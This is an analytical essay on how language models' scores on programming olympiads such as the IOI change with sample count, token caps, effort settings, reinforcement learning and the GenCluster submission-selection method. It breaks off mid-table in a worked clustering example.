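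The same work calculated how far off a prediction could be without assumptions about the shape of the distribution. For the smaller model on MATH, 16 samples per problem would only narrow the share of problems unsolved after 1,000 samples to between 0.09% and 16.8%, even with an unlimited number of problems. With 64 samples per problem, the range would narrow to between 6.6% and 6.8%. Adding problems cannot replace drawing more samples per problem, because problems with p between about 1/1,000 and 1/16 have similar results after 16 samples but very different results after 1,000.

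Prediction is easier when every sample receives a detailed score. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) predicts the best score among many samples by fitting a normal curve to the highest scores in a small pool. This works because the scores come from a reward model, which rates every answer on a continuous scale. A subtask that gives only zero or full points lacks this detail, since a program with one small bug and a completely wrong program both score zero.

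### Subtasks with no correct program

If no program in the pool solves a subtask, p may be zero or just too small for a pool of that size to contain a success, and the curve looks the same either way. On CodeContests, Llama-3-70B-Instruct had no success in 10,000 samples on 87 of 140 problems. The estimated share of problems unsolved at 1,000 samples is 71.3% if all 87 are treated as impossible and 67.8% if each is given a small chance of success. Levi's ceiling has the same weakness, because problems above the ceiling look the same in the data as problems that need more samples.

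Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, show that a model can solve some problems it has failed in every previous attempt. They selected 1,000 hard mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. With another 128 samples per problem, the same model solved 19% of them. On a separate set of 178 MATH problems with no success in 100 attempts, an average of 11.8% were solved with 50 new samples.

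The share for programming may be lower. A model can sometimes guess the final answer to a mathematics problem after faulty reasoning, but a program has to give the right output on every hidden test. The study also used another language model to grade the answers, and any grading errors in the tested model's favour would inflate the figures.

Probably few problems have a p of exactly zero. *Large Language Monkeys* notes that a model that gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability would solve every problem with unlimited samples. In practice, p can be exactly zero if the software excludes the least likely tokens, or if every correct answer needs more reasoning than the token cap allows. For a developer, there is no practical difference between p = 0 and p = 10^(−12). It is more useful to know whether p is close to one divided by the largest number of samples the developer can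 generate.

Even 5,000 failed samples often cannot show whether a larger pool would contain a solution, because p, the chance that a single sample is correct, could still be as high as 0.0006. At that rate, a new pool of 50,000 would almost certainly contain a solution, but at p = 0.000001 the chance would be only 5%. The estimate of p is still imprecise when a few samples succeed. If three of 5,000 programs solve a subtask, the 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 0.00012 to 0.0018, so the chance of a solution in a new pool of 1,000 is anywhere from 12% to 83%.

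The 2025 IOI also had only 39 subtasks from which to estimate a distribution, and subtasks within one problem are related. When predicting results at 5,000 samples from 50, the subtasks with p between about 0.0002 and 0.02 matter most. In the four comparisons above, which predicted results at 1,000 samples from 64, the corresponding range contained 1% to 18% of the problems. At those rates, an olympiad of that size would have at most seven such subtasks, too few to show whether their success rates follow a Beta distribution or any other curve.

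## Why some models gain more from extra samples than others

Samadi and colleagues compared four open-weight models on the 2025 olympiad, using pools of 50, 1,000 and 5,000 samples per subtask and no limit on submissions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored highest by a wide margin and was the only one to reach the gold cutoff of 438.30. Its Score@5000 must be at least 446.75, because GenCluster reached that score using its samples and 50 submissions per problem.

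Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking beat gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-0528 with small sample pools but gained less from larger ones. At 5,000 samples, with every model at its full token cap, both gpt-oss models scored higher than Qwen. A developer who compared Qwen with gpt-oss-20b at 50 samples would have picked the weaker model for a run of 5,000.

The comparison is less reliable for DeepSeek-R1-0528, which had a token cap of 64,000 while the others had 120,000. Its score was still rising at the cap. If a subtask takes 80,000 tokens of reasoning, R1 cannot solve it no matter how many samples it generates, so the cap may have reduced its gain from extra samples as well as its score. Qwen's score stopped improving at about 48,000 tokens, so its token cap does not explain its small gains.

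### One sample against 200

Ficek and colleagues give scores at one sample and at 200 samples per problem for three related models. Nemotron-3-Nano is an NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of which are active per token. Nano-CC is the same model after further training on contest programming. Ultra-CC is the contest version of a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of which are active per token.

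| Model | Score@1 | Score@200 | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase in samples | Gain as a share of points missing at one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 130 | 272 | 142 | 62 | 30% |
| Nano-CC | 291 | 461 | 170 | 74 | 55% |
| Ultra-CC | 304 | 505 | 201 | 87 | 68% |

The gain per tenfold increase is the total gain divided by 2.3, the base-10 logarithm of 200. It is an average over the whole range, and the slope may have been steeper in some parts.

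Before contest training, Nano had the most room to improve but gained the least from extra samples. Nano-CC, the contest-trained version, scores higher with one sample per problem than the original Nano does with 200. If the original Nano kept gaining 62 points per tenfold increase in samples, it would need about 400 per problem to match Nano-CC's single-sample score. The larger Ultra model, before its own contest training, scored 273 with one sample, about the same as the original Nano with 200.

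Ultra-CC leads Nano-CC by 13 points at one sample and by 44 at 200. The Score@200 figures average just five runs, so some of this 31-point increase could be noise. A 20-point subtask that a model solves in half its runs adds a standard error of about 4.5 points to a five-run average. Each model would need about six such subtasks for two standard errors to reach 31 points, so most of the increase is probably real.

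These scores do not show whether size or training caused the difference. Nano-CC was trained on 1.2 million worked solutions, with three passes through the data, and then with reinforcement learning. Ultra-CC was trained on 477,642 solutions in a single pass, with no reinforcement learning on contest problems, although its starting checkpoint had already had some.

### Where the gain comes from

Extra samples add points only on subtasks that a model solves sometimes but not usually. As a hypothetical example, two models attempt a contest with ten subtasks worth 10 points each. Model A solves six subtasks on 80% of attempts and the other four once in a million attempts. Model B solves three subtasks on 80% of attempts, three on 1%, two on 0.1% and two on 0.01%.

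| Samples per subtask | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 24 |
| 50 | 60 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 75 |
| 5,000 | 60 | 88 |

Model A scores twice as high as Model B with one sample, but after 50 samples it gains almost nothing from more. Model B's subtasks vary in difficulty, so it solves more of them as the number of samples grows. Qwen may resemble Model A and gpt-oss-20b may resemble Model B, but confirming this would require each model's success rate on each subtask.

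Variety among the samples affects these success rates. If a model always chose the same algorithm for a subtask and coded it without errors, it would succeed every time or never, and extra samples would not help. A model that tries several algorithms will sometimes pick the right one even when it usually prefers another. But variety among wrong programs does not help. Two models with the same chance of success on a subtask gain equally from extra samples there, even if one writes many different wrong programs and the other repeats a single mistake.

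A change in a model's solve rate that is too small to notice with one sample can have a large effect with hundreds. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, gives the example of a problem that a model solves on 1% of attempts. The model has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 samples. If further training lowers the solve rate to 0.01%, that chance falls to 2.5%, so pass@256 on the problem drops by about 90 percentage points while pass@1 drops by about one.

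### Does reinforcement learning narrow what a pool can reach?

Reinforcement learning on contest or mathematics problems rewards answers that pass an automatic check, and it usually raises pass@1. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that it also reduces the number of problems a model can solve when it has many attempts. On mathematics, programming and visual problems, the trained models did better than their starting models with few attempts per problem, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew.

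In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on competition mathematics for 450 steps. On problems outside the training set, its pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while its pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. Most of the fall came after step 150, at which point pass@256 was still 68.3%.

For programming, Yue and colleagues tested two trained models on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems. In one stretch of about 50 problems, the starting model solved 23 and Coder-R1, one of the trained models, solved 20. After training, the model solved one new problem but no longer solved four others. Five changes are too few to show a real loss, but they found the same crossing pattern in the curves for the full benchmarks.

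One study concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model's existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. It also found that the starting model assigns high probability to the trained model's answers, but tested this on only two problems.

The training method makes this plausible. Ficek and colleagues, for example, used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score better than the others. If every answer fails, there is nothing to reinforce. With groups of 16, the chance of at least one correct answer is 99.7% for a problem the model solves on 30% of attempts, but only 1.6% for one it solves on 0.1% of attempts. Training therefore acts mostly on problems the model can already solve fairly often. The success rate on rarely solved problems changes mainly as a side effect, and can rise or fall.

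Trained models also tend to choose less randomly, which could by itself reduce the variety of their samples. Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of a trained model until its choices were as random as those of its starting model. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's, so lower randomness explains only part of the loss.

By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that a Qwen model trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its starting model at both small and large k. Most of Nano-CC's one-sample gain also came from this kind of training. Its score rose from 130 to 280 after training on solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then to 291 after reinforcement learning. The two stages together raised Score@200 by 189 points. Ficek and colleagues do not report each stage's contribution at 200 samples, so the Nano-CC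 results provide little evidence about whether reinforcement learning narrows the pool of solutions.

### Replies and newer tests

One objection to Yue and colleagues is that a large k gives a model many chances to guess the answer to a mathematics problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which also considers whether the reasoning is correct, and concludes that reinforcement learning does promote correct reasoning. The objection applies less to programming, where lucky guesses are rare.

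*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) also provides contrary evidence on code. It tested DeepCoder, one of the two programming models in Yue and colleagues' study, and a second model trained from the same starting point. Both scored higher than the starting model on LiveCodeBench at every sample count measured. However, the test used only 20 samples per problem, so it could not detect the starting model overtaking them at 50 or 200 samples. In Yue and colleagues' mathematics tests, the starting models caught up at tens or hundreds of samples.

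Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on code in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, drawing 1,024 samples for each of 377 CodeContests problems. The starting model, Qwen3-14B-Base, solved 238 problems at least once. After reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, it solved 240. After training on mathematics and code together, it solved 228, although its pass@1 rose from 19.7% to 31.6%.

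That version lost 22 problems and gained 12. If training were equally likely to add or remove a problem, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time, so the net loss of ten is weak evidence of a general decline. But some individual changes are far too large to be chance. One lost problem was to compute the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The starting model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, in at least one case by sorting the list first, while all the trained model's programs ran out of time. The trained model also had 74 successes on a problem about switching on lamps that the starting model never solved.

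Cheng and colleagues explain both kinds of change by a shift in how often the model uses each strategy. Training on one set of problems makes the model more likely to use the strategies that work there, even on other, similar problems. Rare successes become common on the similar problems those strategies solve, but on the rest the model may stop using a method that worked. Cheng and colleagues prove that such shifts can raise or lower pass@k at large k even if the model learns no new strategy.

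Across 16 answers per question, the average number of strategies fell from 3.24 for the starting model to 2.66 for the version trained on mathematics, with the largest falls on programming problems. On one LiveCodeBench problem, eight of the starting model's answers used binary search and six used slower nested loops, while all 16 of the trained version's answers used binary search. Despite using fewer strategies on average, the trained version solved two more CodeContests problems than the starting model.

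About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence that the strategies were new to the model, because a strategy the starting model used on 5% of attempts would be missing from 44% of sets of 16 answers.

Yang examined the dispute statistically, mainly on mathematics. Two curves can appear to cross by chance, because estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples and tend to err in the same direction. Yang therefore counted a crossing only if the trained model was clearly ahead at some small k and clearly behind at a larger one, allowing for error along the whole curve. Yang tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had studied, at commonly used token caps. Only one narrowly met this criterion, and it no longer did after a correction for testing several models.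 Some of these tests had little power to detect a small loss, so they do not rule one out.

Results were clearer on 1,060 new competition problems with a cap of 32,768 tokens. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters gained 8 and 11 percentage points at k = 1, but each lost 2 points at k = 128. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss. One of the smaller models was ProRL, whose developers had argued that longer training expands the range of problems a model can solve. Neither of the smaller models showed a clear loss on 542 short programming problems with an 8,000-token cap.

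The losses came from a small group of problems. Each of the two smaller models failed all 128 attempts on 33 problems that their shared starting model had solved at least once. More than half of the answers to these problems repeated the same wrong result. The effect of training was hard to predict from the original success rate. For example, the starting model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them in 105 attempts and never solved the other.

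Public models differ in many ways besides their use of reinforcement learning, so Yang also trained five versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested them on 3,000 problems with up to 4,096 samples. The four versions trained with reinforcement learning fell behind the starting model at around 200 samples. At 4,096 samples they trailed by 10 to 17 problems, or at most 0.6 percentage points, and the margins of error included zero. The fifth version, trained on worked solutions, stayed ahead of the starting model throughout and led by 24 problems at the end.

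Together, the newer tests support a weaker claim than Yue and colleagues made. Reinforcement learning can make some problems much harder for a model to solve, but the net loss at large k is usually small, and sometimes there is a gain. Cheng and colleagues found the reverse of the usual pattern on BoxNet, a planning puzzle. Training Google's Gemma 3 on mathematics lowered pass@1 from 9.1% to 7.3% but raised the number of puzzles solved at least once from 16 to 30 out of 100.

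None of these tests can show whether training gives a model new abilities, because training may only have raised a success rate that was too low to show up in 1,024 attempts. The largest model in the newer tests had 32 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to models as large as gpt-oss-120b or Ultra-CC.

### Why the ranking can change between one sample and 5,000

Let F(u) be the share of a contest's points on subtasks that a model solves with probability u or less, counting only full solutions. The expected share of points the model misses with K samples per subtask is then

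K ∫ (1 − u)^(K−1) F(u) du, taken from u = 0 to 1.

This is Yang's formula for pass@k with subtasks weighted by their points. At K = 1 the factor in front of F(u) equals 1 everywhere, so every level of difficulty counts equally. At K = 5,000, more than 99% of the weight falls on values of u below 0.001. The two scores therefore depend on largely different parts of F.

If one model has a lower F than another at every u, it leads at every K. Yang proved that, as K increases, two models' scores change order at most as many times as their F curves cross. The F curves of Model A and Model B cross once, and their scores change order once, somewhere between 50 and 1,000 samples.

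A one-sample score gives almost no information about the part of F that matters at 5,000 samples. A 20-point subtask with a success rate of 0.001 adds 0.02 points to the expected Score@1 and 19.9 to the expected Score@5000. If one model had this success rate on five such subtasks and an otherwise identical model could not solve them at all, their expected scores would differ by 0.1 points at one sample and by 99 points at 5,000.

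## How the maximum generation length changes the score

The chance p that one sample solves a subtask depends on both the model and the token cap. A sample that is still reasoning when it reaches the cap contains no program, so a low cap reduces p. Raising the cap can therefore earn points on some of the same hard subtasks that more samples would solve.

Raising the cap lets long samples finish and leaves the others unchanged, which is different from making the model reason longer. Developers can lengthen the reasoning itself with a higher effort setting, a control that some models offer over how much they reason, or with forced continuation, in which software prevents the model from ending its reasoning. Models also differ in how long they reason without any intervention. Longer reasoning sometimes lowers a score, while a higher cap almost never does.

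### How the cap affects one sample

If L is the token cap, the chance that one sample solves a subtask is

p(L) = P(the program is correct and the sample is at most L tokens long)

Raising L keeps every sample that already counted and may add some longer ones, so p(L) cannot fall as long as the cap doesn't affect what the model writes. Models normally have no information about the cap, and they may respond only weakly when the prompt states one. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3.5-4B, a small Alibaba model, that it had about 4,000 tokens for each problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its average response shrank only from 27,300 to 23,400 tokens, and its accuracy stayed at 76.1%.

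With K independent samples, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p(L))^K. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 samples with a cap of 60,000 tokens and can double either number. The table shows the chance of solving two hypothetical subtasks:

| Subtask | p at 60,000 tokens | p at 120,000 tokens | Original settings | Twice the samples | Twice the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most correct samples are long | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 18% | 33% | 86% |
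| Most correct samples are short | 0.001 | 0.0012 | 63% | 86% | 70% |

When most correct samples are long, doubling the length cap multiplies p by ten, which has the same effect as drawing ten times as many samples. Doubling the cap adds little when most correct samples are short, because five in six of them already fit under the lower cap.

Doubling the generation cap L raises the chance of finding a correct solution more than doubling the number of samples does if p(2L) > 2p(L) − p(L)², where p(L) is the probability that a single sample is correct under cap L. When p(L) is small, p has to roughly double. At equal compute, a smaller rise can be enough, because doubling the cap usually uses less compute than doubling the number of samples. If every correct solution takes more than L tokens, p(L) is zero and drawing more samples at that cap won't help.

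### How often samples run out of room

Zavidnyi and colleagues also ran Qwen3.5-4B on LiveCodeBench and used the stored responses to calculate what the score would have been under lower caps. They then tried forcing an answer when a sample reached the cap, by inserting the marker that ends the reasoning and giving the model 1,024 more tokens to write its program. Both accuracy columns below include that extra allowance.

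| Token cap | Samples that reached it | Accuracy | Accuracy with forced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.1% | 5.3% | 19.8% |
| 8,192 | 81.5% | 19.6% | 29.5% |
| 16,384 | 70.9% | 28.8% | 36.4% |
| 32,768 | 51.8% | 42.7% | 48.4% |
| 65,536 | 45.1% | 44.4% | 54.3% |

Raising the maximum generation length from 16,384 to 32,768 tokens added 14 points to the score, but the next doubling added fewer than two, even though half the samples were still unfinished. Only about a quarter of the samples that finished during that last doubling were correct, compared with almost nine in ten of those that finished earlier.

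Many unfinished samples would probably not finish under a higher cap either, because the model is stuck in a loop. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six programming benchmarks, with a cap of 32,000 tokens. On several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half the samples reached the cap while still reasoning. Across all combinations, 94% of the samples that did so ended in a loop, meaning that the model had repeated the same passage at least three times over 2,000 characters or more.

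That rate may overstate how often contest systems loop, because Twist and colleagues always took the most likely next token instead of drawing one at random. Long reasoning does not necessarily mean a loop. Among samples with more than 16,000 tokens of reasoning that still gave an answer, 99% contained no loop.

Forcing Qwen3.5-4B to answer when it reached the cap raised its accuracy at every cap, so unfinished reasoning often contains enough for the model to write a correct program. But with forced answers, a higher cap can also lower accuracy, because the model writes a different answer at each cutoff. Twist and colleagues found that forcing CodeReason-7B, an NVIDIA model, to answer after a moderate amount of reasoning raised its average accuracy by almost 20 percentage points, although they picked the best cutoff after seeing the results. They also found that OpenReason-7B, another NVIDIA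 model, did best on average with no reasoning.

Even much higher caps can cut stronger models off before they finish. In *GVS5H* (2026), a study of coding tasks, increasing the cap from 128,000 to 250,000 tokens raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 66.8% to 70.0%. GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, never reached 128,000 tokens in 500 runs, so a higher cap would not have changed its score.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the same levelling off at much shorter lengths. Raising the cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and made none worse. On a set of 1,319 questions, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens improved no answers and made one worse. A higher cap cannot make a stored answer worse, so that loss must come from generating the answers again.

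### GenCluster's test of four models

Samadi and colleagues measured Score@5000 on the 2025 olympiad under different token caps. Both gpt-oss models kept improving up to their limit of 120,000 tokens, and R1 kept improving up to its own, lower limit. Qwen3 levelled off at about 48,000 tokens. The gpt-oss models scored lower than R1 and Qwen3 under short caps but overtook them under longer ones. Samadi and colleagues attribute this to the gpt-oss models' longer reasoning on difficult problems.

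A short cap puts models that reason at length at a disadvantage, however well they would score with more tokens. If Samadi and colleagues had compared the four models only under a short cap, they would have ranked gpt-oss-120b below models that it clearly beats at 120,000 tokens.

With 5,000 samples per subtask, a higher cap raises the score only where the lower cap leaves the chance of a correct sample close to zero. If a cap cuts that chance from 50% to 5%, the one-sample score falls sharply, but a pool of 5,000 will still contain about 250 correct programs. Qwen3's score levels off at a cap of about 48,000 tokens because at least one sample has earned nearly every point available from 5,000 samples within that length. Many of its other correct samples may have been longer, so its one-sample score could have kept rising beyond that cap.

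For the gpt-oss models, the steady rise in score means that some points came only from very long samples. The average GenCluster sample was much shorter, at roughly 37,000 tokens (about 7.3 billion tokens across 195,000 samples), which is less than a third of the cap.

Samadi and colleagues do not say whether they shortened stored samples or generated new ones for each cap. If they shortened stored samples, every point on a curve comes from the same pool and the curve cannot fall. If they generated new ones, each point comes from a different pool, and a single lucky program for a hard subtask could change the score there substantially. Luck probably doesn't explain a rise that continues over several caps, but it could shift the point at which Qwen3 appears to level off.

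### Average length and score across models

Models that write more do not necessarily score higher. Ficek and colleagues compared one-sample scores and average output lengths on the 2025 olympiad for two general models and for two versions of Ultra-CC, each trained on solutions from one of them:

| Model | Average tokens per sample | Score@1, out of 600 points |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | about 85,900 | 396 |
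| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 120,500 | 332 |
| Ultra-CC trained on GLM-5.2 solutions | about 84,200 | 356 |
| Ultra-CC trained on DeepSeek-V4-Flash solutions | about 89,600 | 304 |

GLM-5.2 scored about 64 points more than DeepSeek-V4-Flash while using 29% fewer tokens. The two Ultra-CC versions are a closer comparison because they started from the same model. Their lengths differ by only 6%, but their scores differ by about 52 points, so the quality of the training solutions probably mattered much more than length.

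The pattern is similar on LiveCodeBench. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports 89% accuracy for gpt-oss-120b with an average of 10,666 reasoning tokens, and 87% for Qwen3.5-27B with 22,837. On these easier problems, gpt-oss-120b used less than a third as many tokens per sample as GenCluster did on the olympiad.

How much text a model generates depends heavily on the difficulty of the problem. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) gave five models simple tasks of adjustable size, such as adding a list of numbers. The average length of correct answers grew roughly as a power of task size, while the chance of a correct answer fell exponentially. Model size, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, had little effect on length.

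Long answers can be associated with failure without causing it. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on translating logic into formal statements, and the median failed attempt used four to six times as many reasoning tokens as the median successful one. Hard items would produce this pattern even if extra reasoning always helped, because they lead to both longer reasoning and more failures. Within a single subtask, longer reasoning may instead be associated with success, and GenCluster favours programs with longer reasoning when selecting submissions.

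Models can also fail without reaching the token cap. *OEIS-Equiv* (2026) asked models to prove that pieces of code are equivalent, using their highest effort setting and a cap of 128,000 tokens. Median lengths ranged from 60,800 to 114,000 tokens. Most attempts ended before the cap and nearly all of these failed, so a higher cap would have helped little. GLM-5.2 reached the cap most often and proved two tasks, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached it least often and proved none.

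### How training caps shorten reasoning

Developers usually also set a token cap during reinforcement learning, which can permanently change how long a model reasons. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics with a cap of about 8,000 tokens and gave no reward to answers that reached the cap before finishing. On AIME, the trained model beat the original by 42.4 percentage points when both had 8,000 tokens. With 64,000 tokens, it scored 24.6 points below the original because it rarely used the extra tokens.

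On LiveCodeBench, the change did much less harm. The average response length fell from 38,320 to 8,310 tokens, and accuracy at the highest cap was one point below the original model's. A version trained with a cap of 4,000 tokens scored nine points below the original.

A further experiment suggests that the harm comes from cutting reasoning off, not from training on short solutions. Zavidnyi and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on its own correct answers, all within about 4,000 tokens. Training on answers that had ended naturally raised AIME accuracy at the 64,000-token cap by 4.3 points, while training on answers forced by cutting longer reasoning short lowered it by 38.4 points. They ran each version only once, but the difference is very large.

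A cap on generation length during training could explain why Qwen3-235B stopped improving at 48,000 tokens, but Samadi and colleagues did not test this, and Zavidnyi and colleagues trained far smaller models. Ficek and colleagues set a loose cap for Nano-CC, allowing up to 255,144 tokens per sample during reinforcement learning.

Training a model to write shorter responses can reduce accuracy much less than cutting its responses off at a token cap. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compared the two in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Lowering the model's cap from about 8,000 to 2,048 tokens cut average accuracy from 62.4% to 31.9%, and 93% of samples hit the new cap. Two versions trained to use about 2,000 tokens scored 61.0% and 62.3%.

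### Effort settings

A higher effort setting can lower p(L) even when the cap stays the same. More reasoning may make a finished program more likely to be correct, but it also makes the sample more likely to reach the cap before finishing. Suppose every sample finishes at low effort and 40% are correct. If high effort raises accuracy among finished samples to 45% but leaves 20% unfinished, overall accuracy drops to 36%.

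When the maximum generation length is large enough, more effort usually helps on difficult problems. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that output length and accuracy both rose with effort on eight benchmarks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and code. On one set of very hard mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6%. When the same model worked as a coding agent, running commands and editing files over many steps, higher effort always used more tokens but was only weakly linked to accuracy.

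*GameASG-Bench* (2026) tested the earlier DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 47 game-programming tasks:

| Effort | Tasks completed | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 37,699 |
| High | 19 | 138,232 |
| Maximum | 18 | 189,210 |

The gain from low to high effort is unlikely to be due to chance, but the drop of one task at maximum effort could easily be. Maximum effort also passed the largest share of the individual checks within the tasks. These results suggest that the gains had levelled off, not that the extra reasoning did harm.

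Turning reasoning off is the most extreme effort setting. Twist and colleagues found that reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 25 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and 30 on CodeContests. On MBPP Pro, a set of simpler Python tasks, *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) found that reasoning added more than 2,000 tokens per task to the same model's answers, but the gain was indistinguishable from chance.

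A longer generation length can raise the average score and still make a model do worse on particular problems. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), raising the effort of the model Inkling from low to medium gave a net gain of 16 questions, but the model failed all four attempts at medium effort on five questions it had solved at low effort. Some of these losses are probably chance, since a model that solves a question on a quarter of attempts fails four times in a row 32% of the time. If some are real, sampling at several effort settings could solve problems that no single setting solves reliably.

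Higher effort did the clearest harm when the number of steps was limited. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested ten models on operating a computer, with 20 steps to finish each task. High effort improved five models and left four unchanged, but Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 13.5% to 3.0%. It used up its steps on repetitive reasoning and hit the limit in 92% of its failures.

Asking for a particular length in the prompt is much less reliable than using an effort setting. Twist and colleagues asked seven models to reason for at most 8,000 tokens. Only Ai2's OLMo3-7B complied to any great extent, but it still exceeded the limit on 22% of tasks, down from 36%.

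### Forced continuation

Many reasoning models produce a special token when they finish reasoning. In forced continuation, software replaces this token with a word such as "Wait", and the model continues from there. Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, forced up to three continuations per answer in three small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Accuracy rose by 2 to 6 percentage points on grade-school mathematics, but by only 0.1 to 2.7 on AIME 2024. The cap of 9,216 tokens may have limited the AIME gains, because a sample that has already reached the cap cannot continue.

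Forcing a model to reason for much longer can lower its accuracy. In one experiment in *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as forced continuation increased the average reasoning length from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. That final length was about 40 times the initial one, so the result is weak evidence about models that reason for 16,000 tokens without being forced to.

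Zavidnyi and colleagues tested forced continuation on code, using the version of Qwen3.5-4B that they had trained with a 4,000-token cap. They forced up to four continuations per answer, which added 2,650 tokens on average. With a generation cap of 64,000 tokens, LiveCodeBench accuracy rose by five points, just over half of what this version had lost compared with the original model. With a cap of 4,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 5.1 points, most likely because the added tokens pushed answers past the cap.

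Models sometimes also abandon a correct answer when they continue reasoning on their own. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) interrupted six models, including gpt-oss-20b, at many points in their reasoning and asked for an answer each time. Average accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 points lower at the end than at the best stopping point, depending on the model. These figures probably overstate the loss, because the highest of many noisy measurements is likely to be high partly by luck. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) compared Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off and found little evidence that too much reasoning lowers their accuracy.

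Much of the reasoning on coding tasks may be unnecessary but not harmful. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* removed about half of the stored reasoning before the final answer and found no significant drop in accuracy on Python programming and bug fixing. Those tasks are much easier than olympiad problems, on which longer samples were still improving the gpt-oss models' scores at 120,000 tokens.

Reasoning past a correct answer reduces a large pool's chance of success proportionally less than a single sample's. Suppose it turns one correct program in ten into a wrong one. If p, the chance that a single sample is correct, was 0.001, it falls to 0.0009, but the chance that a pool of 5,000 contains a correct program drops only from 99.3% to 98.9%. If p was 0.0002, the pool's chance drops from 63% to 59%.

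## How systems choose which programs to submit

A correct program earns points only if the system submits it. For the 2025 olympiad, GenCluster had up to 195,000 programs and 300 submissions across the six problems, or about one submission for every 650 programs. A system can choose using three kinds of evidence: the programs' behavior on inputs the model wrote, a model's evaluation of the code, and the length of the reasoning that preceded each program.

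### GenCluster step by step

Samadi and colleagues run the pipeline separately for each subtask. It starts with 5,000 samples, excluding those that contain no program or do not compile.

The same model then writes 100 generators and 100 validators. A generator is a short program that prints a random input for the subtask, and a validator checks whether an input obeys the subtask's format and limits. The software works through the generators, keeping each input that at least 75% of the validators accept, until it has 100 inputs. If every validator had to agree, one faulty validator could block every input. The 75% rule still fails if most validators share a mistake, such as overlooking a condition in the problem statement.

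These inputs come without correct answers, because generating the answers would require a program already known to be correct. Running programs on them can show that two programs differ, but not which one is right. The software runs every program on all 100 inputs and clusters together only programs whose outputs match on every input. If the programs in a cluster print nothing on one of the inputs, usually because they crashed, the software discards the whole cluster. An invalid input that gets past the validators can therefore eliminate correct programs, because they may crash on it. Correct programs can also end up in different clusters if the problem accepts more than one answer.

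A tournament then ranks the clusters by number of wins. The program with the longest reasoning represents each cluster and plays ten games against representatives of randomly chosen clusters. In each game, the model reads the problem and two programs, reasons about them, scores each from 0 to 10 and names the better one. Each program appears first in about half its games, because models that compare two answers can favour one position. Samadi and colleagues write in their discussion of limitations that the model also sees the reasoning behind each program, but their published prompt contains only the problem and the code. The prompt also omits the test inputs on which the two programs disagreed.

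The system starts with the last subtask, which is usually the hardest. It submits one program from the top-ranked cluster, then one from the next, and so on, returning to the top cluster after reaching the end of the list. Within a cluster, it submits programs with longer reasoning first. Once a subtask is fully solved, the system skips its remaining clusters. Samadi and colleagues do not specify how the turns are divided between unsolved subtasks, but they say they follow OpenAI's o1-ioi, which rotates over the subtasks from hardest to easiest. With an average of 6.5 subtasks per problem, an even division would give each subtask about eight of the 50 submissions, and the remaining subtasks would get more once the easy ones are solved.

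### A pool of six programs

Suppose a subtask asks for the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list, where a run must contain at least one number. A model writes six programs, and the system has three test inputs:

| Program | Reasoning tokens | Output for 3, −1, 4 | Output for −2, −5 | Output for 2, −9, 5 | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60,000 | 6 | −2 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 20,000 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
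| C | 45,000 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
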